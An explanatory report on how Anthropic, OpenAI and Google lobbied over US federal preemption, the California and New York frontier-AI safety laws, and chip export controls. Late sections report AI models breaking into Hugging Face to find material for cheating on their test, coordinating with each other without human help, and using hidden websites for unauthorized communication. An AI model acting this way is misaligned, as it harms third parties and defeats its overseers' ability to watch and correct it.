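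The strongest argument for blocking state laws before passing a federal one came from outside the industry. *The Case for a Targeted AI Moratorium* (Fung, 2025), from the Progressive Policy Institute, a centrist Democratic think tank, compared AI with data privacy. While Congress stalled on privacy, dozens of states wrote their own laws. Fung argued that national bills failed in 2022 and 2024 because the state laws were by then too different to reconcile. Many Americans still have no privacy protection. If Fung is right, Amodei's plan to let states act in the meantime could make the federal law he wanted harder to pass.

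The history fits another explanation just as well. Congress had also failed to pass a general privacy law in the years before the states began to act, when there were no state laws to reconcile. The state laws gave companies a reason to want a federal one.

A similar problem weakened the whole case for a moratorium without a federal standard. Companies dislike the patchwork of state laws, so supporters of a safety law can offer preemption in exchange for strong federal rules. If Congress had blocked state laws for ten years without getting anything in return, Google and OpenAI would have had much less reason to accept those rules later.

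### What Anthropic proposed instead

On July 7, six days after the Senate vote, Anthropic published a transparency framework that could work as a federal or a state law. It would apply only to the largest developers, with suggested cutoffs of around $100 million in annual revenue or around $1 billion a year in research or capital spending. These companies would have to publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, including biological weapons and models that act against their developers' wishes. They would also have to publish a summary of their tests when they released a model. Lying about whether they were following the plan would be illegal.

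Anthropic already did much of what the proposal would have required. The new part was the penalty for lying, since no state or federal law at the time specifically punished a frontier developer for abandoning its published safety framework and pretending otherwise. The proposal gave no one the power to stop a release, and a company could have complied by publishing an inadequate plan and following it.

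Two weeks later the White House published its AI Action Plan, which criticized states with "burdensome AI regulations". Anthropic praised the plan's support for government testing and for research on how to understand and control AI models, but "would have liked to see the report do more" on transparency. It also argued that safety rules need not slow anyone down, because the leading developers already followed voluntary ones. An opponent of regulation could use the same fact to argue that companies were behaving well without a law.

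On state laws, Anthropic repeated Amodei's "blunt instrument" phrase. All three companies accepted that federal law might one day override state law, but they disagreed about what should be required in return. OpenAI had offered voluntary testing, Google hadn't named any duty, and Anthropic wanted a binding federal rule first. Anthropic had not explained how strong that rule would have to be to justify overriding state law.

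### The autumn revival and Trump's order

The Senate vote slowed the companies for only a few weeks. By August, after five states had passed significant AI laws, OpenAI, Google and Meta were again pressing the White House and the Republican Congress to block state rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025). In September Cruz included the moratorium in a new legislative plan. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said on Fox News Sunday that more than 1,000 state AI bills could produce a confusing patchwork, and he asked for a national law that would balance safety with innovation, according to IBTimes UK's *Google CEO Sundar Pichai Urges US Congress to Pass a National AI*. In November OpenAI also opposed a patchwork of state laws.

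That month Republican lawmakers were again circulating language to stop states from enforcing their AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, suggested putting it in the annual defense bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Then a leaked draft executive order showed that the administration meant to act against state laws without Congress. Opponents, including some Republican state leaders, delayed the order for a few weeks, according to Sanders and Schneier. Congress passed the defense bill without the moratorium.

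Trump signed the order on December 11, 2025. It directed the attorney general to create a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it found most burdensome. States with laws on the list could lose some of their federal broadband money. Trump also told his advisers to draft a federal law that would override state rules, with exceptions for matters such as child safety.

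The order gave OpenAI and Google less than they wanted, because a president can sue a state or withhold some of its money but can't repeal its laws. The privacy group EPIC made that objection when it fought federal moves against state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Developers still have to obey a state law until a court strikes it down, so the order left the patchwork of state laws in place and made its future less certain. Many legislators were undeterred, and six months later states were increasingly passing AI laws, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

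Amodei described this period in a post on X in early December 2026, which 凤凰网's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026) published in full in Chinese translation. He wrote that Anthropic had mostly been on the defensive in 2025 and 2026. It had fought several attempts to preempt state AI laws, often in private, and had paid for a campaign against Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes AI regulation. He thought this was partly why some government departments had been hostile to Anthropic. His account is favorable to the company, but Anthropic's public statements from 2025 support the main claim.

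### Anthropic's own preemption bill

In 2026, members of Congress began to offer federal rules in exchange for overriding state laws. In June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, circulated a draft that would override state laws for three years. A safety group thought the draft did too little about advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). On July 23 they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require the largest developers to publish safety information, report serious incidents and accept independent audits, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

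On October 16 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarized the bill's main terms. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and regularly assess each developer and its models. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent danger would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing the assessment.

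The government could then try to block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

| Proposal | State laws it would override | What would replace them |
|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, May 2025 | Nearly all AI laws, for ten years | Nothing |
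| Cruz–Blackburn compromise, June 2025 | Most AI laws, for five years | Nothing |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Laws governing frontier AI; child safety laws would survive | Transparency, incident reports and audits by licensed evaluators |
| Anthropic's draft, October 2026 | The same, plus states' power to suspend a model because of catastrophic risk | Assessments by registered evaluators; a power to block models through the courts |

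Safety advocates strongly criticized Anthropic's draft bill. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026), the journalist Shakeel Hashim called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Evaluators would need no license and could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expected them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would give no special weight to the views of the department or the evaluator. The court would have to consider how a block might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety group, said the bill made him "viscerally angry" and complained that the court would not have to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

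The draft would also have overridden the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. It gave the Commerce Department no power to set standards for evaluators or define what made a model safe, so only Congress could have tightened the rules later. This is hard to reconcile with Amodei's June 2025 essay, in which he objected to the moratorium because AI was changing too fast for a rule that nobody could adjust for ten years. His company was now proposing a federal system that the responsible agency couldn't adjust and that would have stopped states from going further.

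Hashim did praise parts of it, including the rules on companies' security and the provisions on AI that automates AI research. He thought Anthropic was protecting itself from a capricious government. That is plausible, because the administration froze Anthropic's models in June 2026, and a company with that experience would naturally want a judge between itself and the Commerce Department.

### Anthropic's answer

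Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied within days. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprinted the reply with Mowshowitz's objections. Cimino wrote that since 2024 Anthropic had wanted Congress to override state AI safety laws only in return for "a very strong federal standard", and that any preemption should be "scalpel-like". He cited federal laws on nuclear safety and high-risk medical devices as precedents. States would keep their laws on child protection and whistleblowers, and people could still sue companies under state common law. Anthropic had copied its damage and casualty thresholds from California law. Cimino promised to make it clearer that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down its models.

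Cimino also wrote that the draft included preemption because some members of Congress had deep reservations about passing any AI law that did not limit regulation at either the state or the federal level. That is a practical reason to include preemption, but not a reason to make it so broad in exchange for so little.

Mowshowitz thought the draft fell far short of the strong standard Cimino described. Cimino had compared the court process for blocking models to how officials handle urgent workplace or chemical hazards. Mowshowitz objected that those are ordinary dangers, while mistakes with frontier AI might be irreversible, so the government should be able to withdraw a model first and argue in court afterwards.

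Amodei answered the critics in his December post. He took responsibility for two mistakes: Anthropic should not have packaged the text to look like a complete bill, and the preemption clause was too broad. He said he had not read the draft because the company was only trying to put some of its published ideas into legal language at the request of congressional offices, and did not mean it to be even a first draft of a full safety law. But when the draft leaked, a company spokesperson told Politico that these were "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", which sounds like a real request for legislation.

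He made a better argument about the courts. He wrote that an agency that can block any model at will may never have to develop a rigorous process and could end up more lenient about what it approves, while an agency that must justify itself to a judge may become stricter in practice. This is possible, since a president or a company can more easily pressure an agency with unlimited discretion. But the argument only supports involving a court. It doesn't explain why the court should weigh the downsides of blocking a model and not the downsides of allowing it.

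In his post, he credited Anthropic with a key role in passing the Illinois law, which he called the strongest in the country. But the preemption clause in Anthropic's draft would have overridden that law before it took effect.

### Federal legislation in December 2026

Congress had not passed a law on the safety of frontier models, so the state laws remained in force or were about to take effect. In mid-September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. One would require developers to be transparent, report incidents and accept outside audits.

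Amodei wasn't sure Anthropic would write another bill, and thought it might instead give lawmakers a looser framework to draw on. The company would judge state and federal bills by the ideas in his November essay.

He also changed Anthropic's condition for preemption. In 2025 he had wanted a federal transparency rule that would eventually replace the state ones. Now, according to 凤凰网, he wanted federal law mainly to set minimum standards that states could exceed. That would protect laws like the one in Illinois, but it would also keep much of the patchwork that Anthropic had called burdensome in July 2025. If Cimino was right about Congress, it would make a federal law harder to pass, because some members might refuse to vote for one that let states add their own rules.

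## What did each company do about the California and New York safety bills?

Anthropic backed California's SB 53 shortly before it passed. OpenAI asked the governor for an exemption that would have covered most of the companies concerned, and Google left the argument to its trade associations. A year later, OpenAI wanted California to make the law stricter. The dispute began in 2024 over SB 1047, a tougher bill that none of the three supported without reservation.

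### SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. According to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024), it covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to test whether such a model could help someone attack infrastructure, cause mass casualties or make biological and other weapons. They would also have needed a way to shut down the models they controlled, and could not have released unreasonably risky ones, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*. The bill did not require official approval before release, but it went well beyond a transparency rule because the state attorney general could have gone to court before any harm occurred.

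Google told lawmakers that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment". OpenAI opposed it in an August 21 letter from Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer (OpenAI, 2024). Kwon argued that the federal government should handle weapons risks, and that states would compete with Washington for the few people who understood those risks. He was happy for states to write laws on deepfakes or bias in hiring.

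Kwon's argument depended on there being a federal policy. He cited President Biden's executive order on AI, the voluntary commitments companies had made to the White House, and several bills in Congress. Wiener had already warned that the Republican platform promised to repeal the order, and Trump repealed it five months after Kwon's letter. Congress had still passed no law on frontier models more than two years later.

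In July 2024, Anthropic offered to support the bill if Wiener changed it, and asked him to hold companies responsible for catastrophes they caused instead of enforcing rules in advance. In August, he dropped a planned state agency called the Frontier Model Division, removed a perjury penalty and changed the legal standard for developers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024). Wiener said the changes took Anthropic's concerns into account.

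On the day OpenAI sent its letter, Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom on behalf of Anthropic (2024) that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", though he said he was not certain of this. The letter leaned cautiously toward the bill, although people often remember it as an endorsement. Amodei objected to the attorney general's power to act before any harm occurred, to short deadlines for reporting incidents, and to whistleblower protections he thought employees could abuse. He also said that companies like his could probably manage the cost of complying, which weakens Google's claim, since Anthropic was much smaller and had less money to spend on compliance.

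Amodei wrote in the letter that any law on frontier models had to require transparency, create a harder incentive such as stronger liability, and avoid unnecessary burdens. He argued that under transparency alone, a company could declare "very weak safety and security practices" and face only public disapproval. He also wrote that stricter rules, like those for aircraft, might make sense in as little as two to three years. He asked for an aviation-style regulator in June 2026, slightly ahead of that schedule, so his later change of mind was less abrupt than it looked.

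Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. The San Francisco Public Press reported that 165 companies and organizations had registered opposition to the bill. Newsom then asked a group of academics and other experts for advice. Their June 2025 report recommended a "trust but verify" approach, and Wiener rebuilt his bill around it.

### What SB 53 requires

Newsom signed the new bill, SB 53, on September 29, 2025. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) called it "very light-touch" and much narrower than its predecessor. SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, but most of its duties apply only to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The San Francisco Public Press counted five such companies in the Bay Area: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI.

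These companies must publish and follow a safety framework. If they change it significantly, they have 30 days to publish the new version and their reasons. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a report that summarizes their risk assessments and any work by outside evaluators. Every three months, they must send the state a confidential summary of the risks from models they use internally.

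The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model that helps with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without real human oversight, or escapes its developer's control.

Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services. They must alert the authorities within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law protects employees in safety roles who report serious dangers, and bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation.

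The San Francisco Public Press divided SB 53's $1 million fine by 50 victims and got $20,000 per life. This figure is misleading because the fine punishes a company for failing to publish, report or follow its own framework, and victims can still sue under ordinary law. But *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, confirms that SB 53 creates no new liability for harm, so the bill lacks the stronger incentive that Amodei called essential in 2024.

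### What lawmakers took out

Lawmakers weakened SB 53 on August 29 and again on September 5, days before the final votes.

| Provision | Earlier draft | Final bill |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Compulsory from 2030 | None |
| Annual revenue at which the main duties begin | $100 million | $500 million |
| Highest fine | $10 million | $1 million |
| Theft of, or tampering with, model weights | Report if it could lead to safety risks | Report only if it causes death or injury |
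| Whistleblower protection | Included contractors | Employees only |
| Risk assessments of models used internally | Public | Confidential summaries |
| Changing which companies are covered | Attorney general could do it | A state agency advises the legislature |

One change went the other way, and lowered the number of victims that makes a risk catastrophic from 100 to 50.

The missing audits matter most. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* described the result as more "trust" than "verify", since the state would learn of a company's broken promises mainly through insiders. Insiders are less likely to speak up now that contractors have lost protection, because companies often hire outsiders to attack their models and look for dangerous behavior.

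Nobody has taken responsibility for the cuts. Wiener's spokesman said the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups and academics all took part in the discussions. Anthropic gave technical help, and Wiener negotiated with TechNet, the trade group to which Google belongs. When reporters asked who wanted each change, his office said it was "unable to answer these questions". So it is impossible to say which of the cuts, if any, Anthropic, OpenAI or Google requested.

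### Anthropic's endorsement

Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 on September 8, three days after the last cuts to the bill. The company repeated that it would prefer a federal law to a patchwork of state laws, but wrote that "powerful AI advancements won't wait for consensus in Washington."

Anthropic mainly argued that if disclosure stayed voluntary, a lab that felt a rival catching up would be tempted to disclose less. If the law made everyone disclose, no company could gain an advantage by disclosing less. This is a good argument, and it doesn't depend on Anthropic being more virtuous than its competitors. But like the transparency rule Amodei had proposed in June, the bill would burden Anthropic very little.

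Anthropic named three improvements it wanted. It worried that a threshold based on computing power could miss some dangerous models, it wanted developers to publish more detail about their tests, and it thought regulators should be able to update the rules. Lawmakers had just removed the attorney general's power to make some of those updates. Anthropic did not mention liability, or the audits that lawmakers had also removed. A year later, the draft federal bill it showed to Congress gave the Commerce Department no power to set standards for evaluators, which seems inconsistent with Anthropic's earlier view that regulators should be able to update the rules.

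Anthropic's endorsement still took some independence, because it was the only frontier developer on the committee's list of supporters and the industry's trade groups opposed the bill. But the endorsement came late, four days before the Assembly passed the bill 57 to 7. The Senate followed by 29 to 8, and these margins suggest the bill would have passed without Anthropic. Anthropic's support probably mattered more to Newsom, who had vetoed SB 1047 amid claims that it was unworkable for the AI industry.

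### OpenAI's letter to Newsom

OpenAI had separately approached Governor Newsom on August 11, 2025, when SB 53 still contained the audits. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) asked Newsom to treat frontier developers as compliant with California's requirements "when they sign onto a parallel regulatory framework", such as the European Union's Code of Practice, or when they make a safety agreement with a federal agency. Lehane did not name the bill.

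The EU's AI Act puts legal duties on companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe. The voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to meet those duties, and companies that sign it promise, among other things, to assess and reduce the most serious risks of their models. The federal agency Lehane meant was CAISI, the government's AI testing center.

Under his proposal, a company could have complied by signing either the Code or an agreement with federal testers, without showing California that it was following the Code or that the testers had found its model safe. OpenAI had just announced that it would sign the Code and already had an agreement with CAISI, so it would have qualified on both counts before SB 53 became law. Transformer reported that most frontier developers except Meta had already signed the Code, so nearly all of OpenAI's competitors would have qualified too, and the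 law's own requirements would have applied to almost no one.

The public would also have lost information. Wiener's office said that under EU rules companies disclose their safety plans privately to a government agency, while SB 53 makes them publish a less detailed version. CAISI does not have to publish its findings either. California's attorney general also could not have fined OpenAI for breaking a promise in its safety framework.

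Lehane made other reasonable points besides the federal testers' access to classified knowledge. Making a company write the same report for three governments has no benefit, and he wanted California to spare small developers, which SB 53 did. His comparison with the California Environmental Quality Act, a 1970 law that people have used to delay housing, was much weaker. That law delays individual projects while officials and courts review them, but nothing in SB 53 lets anyone delay a model.

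The blogger nomadsvagabonds made the most detailed criticism in *The Safe Harbor Trap*. Harmonizing two sets of rules means aligning their definitions and paperwork while each government can still enforce its own, but Lehane was asking for one set to replace the other. The blogger also objected that the Code is voluntary. That objection is weaker than it seems, because the AI Act binds a company that sells in Europe whether or not it signs the Code. But European officials enforce the Act for Europeans, and California would have had no say if they enforced it badly.

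Miles Brundage, who used to run policy research at OpenAI, doubted that the company's aim was harmony. He pointed out on X that OpenAI had never laid out coherent principles for federal AI regulation, and suspected that it just wanted to "make the number of bills go down." The letter resembles the deal Lehane offered the White House in March, under which companies that volunteered for federal testing would escape state safety rules. Both times, Lehane asked for relief from binding laws in return for cooperation that OpenAI had already chosen.

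California's lawmakers adopted the sensible part of the idea. Under SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services can accept compliance with a federal rule in place of the state's incident-reporting requirements, but only if that rule is at least as strict and is meant to address catastrophic risk. A company using this route has to follow the federal rule, not just sign a document.

### Google and its trade associations

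Google took no public position on SB 53 in its own name. The committee's analysis lists neither Google nor OpenAI among the bill's dozens of supporters and nine opponents. The San Francisco Public Press also found no public position from Google.

Several groups that Google belongs to opposed the bill. Gizmodo named two of them, the Consumer Technology Association and Chamber of Progress. TechNet said it would oppose the bill unless lawmakers amended it, and explained why in a joint letter with the California Chamber of Commerce and the Computer and Communications Industry Association. The three groups thought the reporting rules could expose trade secrets, called a $1 million fine for a possible paperwork error excessive, and wanted companies to have 60 days to correct mistakes before any penalty.

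They also complained that a law based on company size would miss dangerous models from small developers, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek. The governor's experts had made the same point, so it deserves to be taken seriously. The obvious remedy is to cover more companies, but the industry had spent the previous year arguing that SB 1047 would crush small ones.

A trade group doesn't speak for every member, but Google had shown it was willing to object in its own name when it signed its own letter against SB 1047 a year earlier. It may have found SB 53, the weaker bill, tolerable, or it may have preferred to let others take the blame for opposing it. Meanwhile, Google's lobbyists were reportedly pressing the Senate for the moratorium, which would have stopped California from enforcing SB 53.

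### The subpoenas

In October 2025, after Newsom had signed SB 53, Nathan Calvin wrote on X that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home with a subpoena from OpenAI while lawmakers were debating the bill. Calvin was the general counsel of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored the bill. He said OpenAI wanted his private messages with California legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees, and that he had kept quiet so as not to distract from the bill. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that also supported SB 53, said it had received a subpoena too.

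OpenAI issued the subpoenas in the lawsuit Elon Musk had brought over the company's plan to restructure. Kwon replied publicly that OpenAI had good reason to ask who was funding Encode and whether Musk was involved, because the group had filed a brief on Musk's side. Calvin said that Encode had no communications with Musk to hand over.

Kwon's explanation is plausible for the questions about money and Musk, but it does not explain why OpenAI needed Calvin's conversations with state legislators, which had no obvious connection to Musk's lawsuit. Calvin accused the company of using the case to intimidate its critics. There is no proof of that intention, and the bill passed anyway, but a small nonprofit that gets such a demand has to find lawyers and may hesitate to oppose the company again. Even Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote on X that "this doesn't seem great."

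### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed its own bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. Like SB 53, it required safety frameworks and incident reports, but it was stricter. Developers would have had 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days under SB 53. Fines could have reached $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. State officials could have read most of what companies redacted from their published plans. The bill also barred developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, as SB 1047 would have done.

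Anthropic did not support the New York bill at this stage. Co-founder Jack Clark wrote on X that the company had no official position, but that the bill seemed too broad and might put smaller companies at risk. The concern about smaller companies was odd, since the bill applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power. Anthropic seems to have found a law with large fines and a ban on risky releases harder to accept than a transparency rule.

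Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, after negotiating changes that brought it much closer to California's law. The changes removed the ban on releasing risky models but kept the 72-hour deadline. According to *New York RAISE Act*, published by The Paypers in November 2026, the law will apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and set fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, a tenth of the original maximum. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, and New York has already opened registration for the companies it covers.

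Anthropic and OpenAI both welcomed the signed version of New York's bill and urged Congress to follow. Google is not known to have taken a position in its own name. OpenAI's support was new. Four months earlier, Lehane had wanted companies to be able to sign an agreement instead of following state rules of this kind. By December, though, California had already enacted its law, and a second state law that closely matched it was a much smaller problem for OpenAI than one with different rules would have been.

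### Reverse federalism

In February 2026, the watchdog group the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, as Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards on models with a high cybersecurity risk, to stop them from deceiving people or sabotaging safety work. OpenAI had put its new coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, in that category, and the Midas Project said it was released without those safeguards. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but admitted that its wording was "ambiguous". The dispute exposed a weakness in the law, which lets California punish a company for breaking its own rules but leaves the company to write those rules and interpret them first.

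That April, still seeking protection from lawsuits, OpenAI supported an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would have limited when people could sue developers over catastrophes such as 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. According to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026), the bill would protect developers that had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published safety reports. Transparency would therefore help shield them from liability, which Amodei had wanted in 2024 because he thought transparency alone was too weak.

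By July, Lehane (2026) was calling his approach to the states "reverse federalism" in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*. States would pass matching laws until they amounted to a national standard, which Congress could then adopt. He praised California, New York and Illinois, but warned other states against "policy creep" and thought they should leave highly technical reviews to federal experts. Illinois's new law, SB 315, requires the independent audits that California had dropped.

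He published this on July 15, six days before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack.

### An incident the law did not cover

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that the two OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face in July exploited a security flaw and were looking for information that would help them cheat on their test. OpenAI staff later told a security conference that the models had worked together through message boards, without human help. Within days, Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar break-ins by their own models.

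OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face incident to California. SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident: theft of or tampering with a model's weights that causes death or injury; actual harm from a catastrophic risk; loss of control of a model that causes death or injury; and a model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The fourth category comes closest, but it covers a model deceiving its developer, not attacking someone else. Politico reported that the incident fell outside the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

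New York's original bill would have been more likely to catch the incident. It would have required companies to report events, including a model acting without a user's request, that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". Models escaping a test and hacking a real company seem to fit that description. The industry had objected to broad reporting duties as needless paperwork, but those duties were meant to bring this kind of event to light.

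### OpenAI asks for stricter rules

On August 3, Hugging Face's chief executive called for a law that would make AI companies disclose such attacks. On August 21, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53, which it called an "important foundation" in a post quoted by Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The company wanted developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could get past another organization's security and compromise its confidential information, and it wanted stronger cybersecurity rules throughout a model's development.

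No other major lab had asked for changes to the law. The request was quite narrow. It covered the kind of accident OpenAI had just had, but not the audits, higher fines and contractor protections that lawmakers had removed in 2025. It came in the last days of the legislative session, leaving little time to act on it.

OpenAI went further on September 9, when Lehane (2026) asked Congress for compulsory national safety rules and endorsed four California bills in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. One bill creates a system for approving independent organizations that assess AI risks, and another sets standards for AI auditors. The other two cover chatbots for children and the screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which someone could use to make a dangerous virus. Lehane admitted that OpenAI had not previously endorsed some of these bills, and said the recent jump in AI capabilities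 had made it reconsider.

All four bills had already passed the legislature, so the endorsements could influence only Newsom. He signed the two on assessors and auditors the same day, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). Lehane also wrote that OpenAI "has supported" SB 53, but it did so only after Newsom signed the bill. The Next Web reported that Calvin had already called a similar line in the August post "a little funny" because he remembered how OpenAI had behaved in 2025.

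Lehane wanted companies to promptly notify, in writing, organizations whose systems their models had broken into. OpenAI's conduct shows why that should be a legal duty. Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had used more than ten previously undisclosed websites for unauthorized communication and had turned a German website into a message board for other agents. Company officials had known about the German site for weeks and kept it quiet.

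OpenAI similarly helped to shape a chatbot bill that it might once have fought. *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026) describes tense negotiations over the law, which is named after a teenager who killed himself after consulting ChatGPT. Anthropic and Google also took part, and Anthropic secured an exemption because it does not allow users under 18. That reason is fair, but the exemption also shows that Anthropic bargains over its own obligations as other companies do.

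### Lesson learned or barrier to rivals?

The dates suggest that the attack explains only part of OpenAI's reversal. OpenAI had accepted the state laws, including audits in Illinois, before it disclosed the break-in, so the incident cannot explain its general change of strategy. A better explanation for that change is that the moratorium had failed, the laws existed, and matching laws were preferable to conflicting ones. But in July Lehane was still warning the states against adding more, and five weeks later OpenAI asked for an addition covering models in training. The attack is the obvious reason for that request.

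The other explanation is that strict rules hurt OpenAI's competitors more than OpenAI. Darren Kimura, chief executive of AI Squared, which sells systems for controlling AI, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that new monitoring duties would require staff, technology and committees that younger companies would struggle to afford, creating a "moat" around the established ones. OpenAI (2025) had made a similar point in its summary of the letter to Newsom: "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot."

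A serious problem with the moat theory is that SB 53's main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. A start-up would be affected only if lawmakers lowered that threshold, and OpenAI didn't ask them to. Lehane wrote in September that safety requirements should apply to a "handful of well-resourced laboratories" and not to start-ups. The rivals that would bear the cost are Google, Meta, Anthropic and xAI, which can afford it.

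A subtler commercial motive fits better. OpenAI said that its new safeguards had brought "great cost and delays" to its research, and a company that has already paid for security benefits if the law makes its largest competitors pay too. Anthropic had used the same reasoning when it endorsed SB 53, and it is a good reason to regulate. A Google DeepMind employee quoted by The Next Web doubted that one company's restraint would achieve much and asked, "Do you think xAI would ever slow down voluntarily?"

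OpenAI also stood to improve its reputation, which mattered because it was preparing to sell shares to the public and its models had just hacked a stranger's computers. Kimura thought the commercial advantage and the need for protection could both be real, and the evidence is consistent with that. The request committed OpenAI to less new work than it would have a few months earlier, because by September it said it was already monitoring everything its Astra model did. Both OpenAI and Anthropic were most willing to support a legal requirement once they were already meeting it.

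## Why did they disagree over selling AI chips abroad?

Amodei thought the number of advanced chips China could get would largely decide which country built the most powerful AI, so Anthropic wanted tighter limits on selling them abroad. Altman doubted that export controls could hold China back, and OpenAI was planning large data centers in countries whose chip imports the Diffusion Rule would have capped. Google complained about the cost to its cloud business and said less about China. Anthropic later added the argument most directly related to catastrophic risk, that a long American lead would make AI safer.

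### Amodei's argument after DeepSeek

After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, Nvidia's share price fell about 17%. Investors worried that developers would need fewer chips if a Chinese company could build a good model cheaply. Some critics concluded that export controls had failed, but Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that cheaper training made the controls more important.

He started from the fact that models improve fairly predictably as developers spend more on training them. He supposed, for example, that a $1 million model might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. Better methods and better chips lower the cost of reaching each level, and he guessed that this cost was falling by a factor of about four a year. But smarter models are worth so much to companies that they put the savings into training better ones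 and spend as much as before, or more, so efficiency increases the demand for chips.

He then argued that DeepSeek had not beaten this trend and that its success was no evidence that chips had stopped mattering. DeepSeek reported spending about $6 million to train V3, the model R1 was built on, while Anthropic had spent a few tens of millions on Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to twelve months earlier. Ordinary progress would explain a three- or fourfold fall in cost, and he thought V3 was enough worse than the American models to explain another factor of two, so a model eight times cheaper would have been normal. R1 added a newer stage of training on which every company was still spending little, so several could briefly catch up. DeepSeek also reportedly had about 50,000 Nvidia chips worth roughly $1 billion, which Amodei guessed was within a factor of two or three of what the big American labs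 had.

Amodei expected that building AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars, and that it would most likely happen in 2026 or 2027. He thought American companies would have the chips, and that if China had them too, it might pull ahead militarily by putting more of its talent and money into weapons. If China couldn't get them, the US and its allies would lead alone, at least for a time. He argued that well-enforced export controls could keep China from getting millions of chips, because smugglers can hide $1 billion of trade but would find it much harder to hide $10 billion. He also wanted the H20 banned.

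Amodei was right that falling costs are no reason to lift the controls, as long as companies keep wanting smarter models. His argument that the controls could leave only the US and its allies with the best AI is weaker, because another country could steal a finished model. Anthropic itself warned the White House in March that one theft could undo the effect of the controls, but Amodei did not discuss theft in the essay.

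The danger he described was that an authoritarian government would win. He didn't mention AI escaping human control or terrorists misusing it. He hoped that AI systems able to build smarter AI might turn a temporary American lead into a lasting one.

### Anthropic defends the Diffusion Rule

*Securing America's compute advantage*, published on April 30, 2025, summarized Anthropic's formal comment on the Diffusion Rule. It predicted that by 2027, training AI could cost countries with older chips ten times as much as countries with the latest American ones. Anthropic tied this to computing power doubling every two years, but at that rate a tenfold gap takes more than six years to open. The doubling alone would produce that gap by 2027 for a country limited to chips from about 2020, and DeepSeek's were newer.

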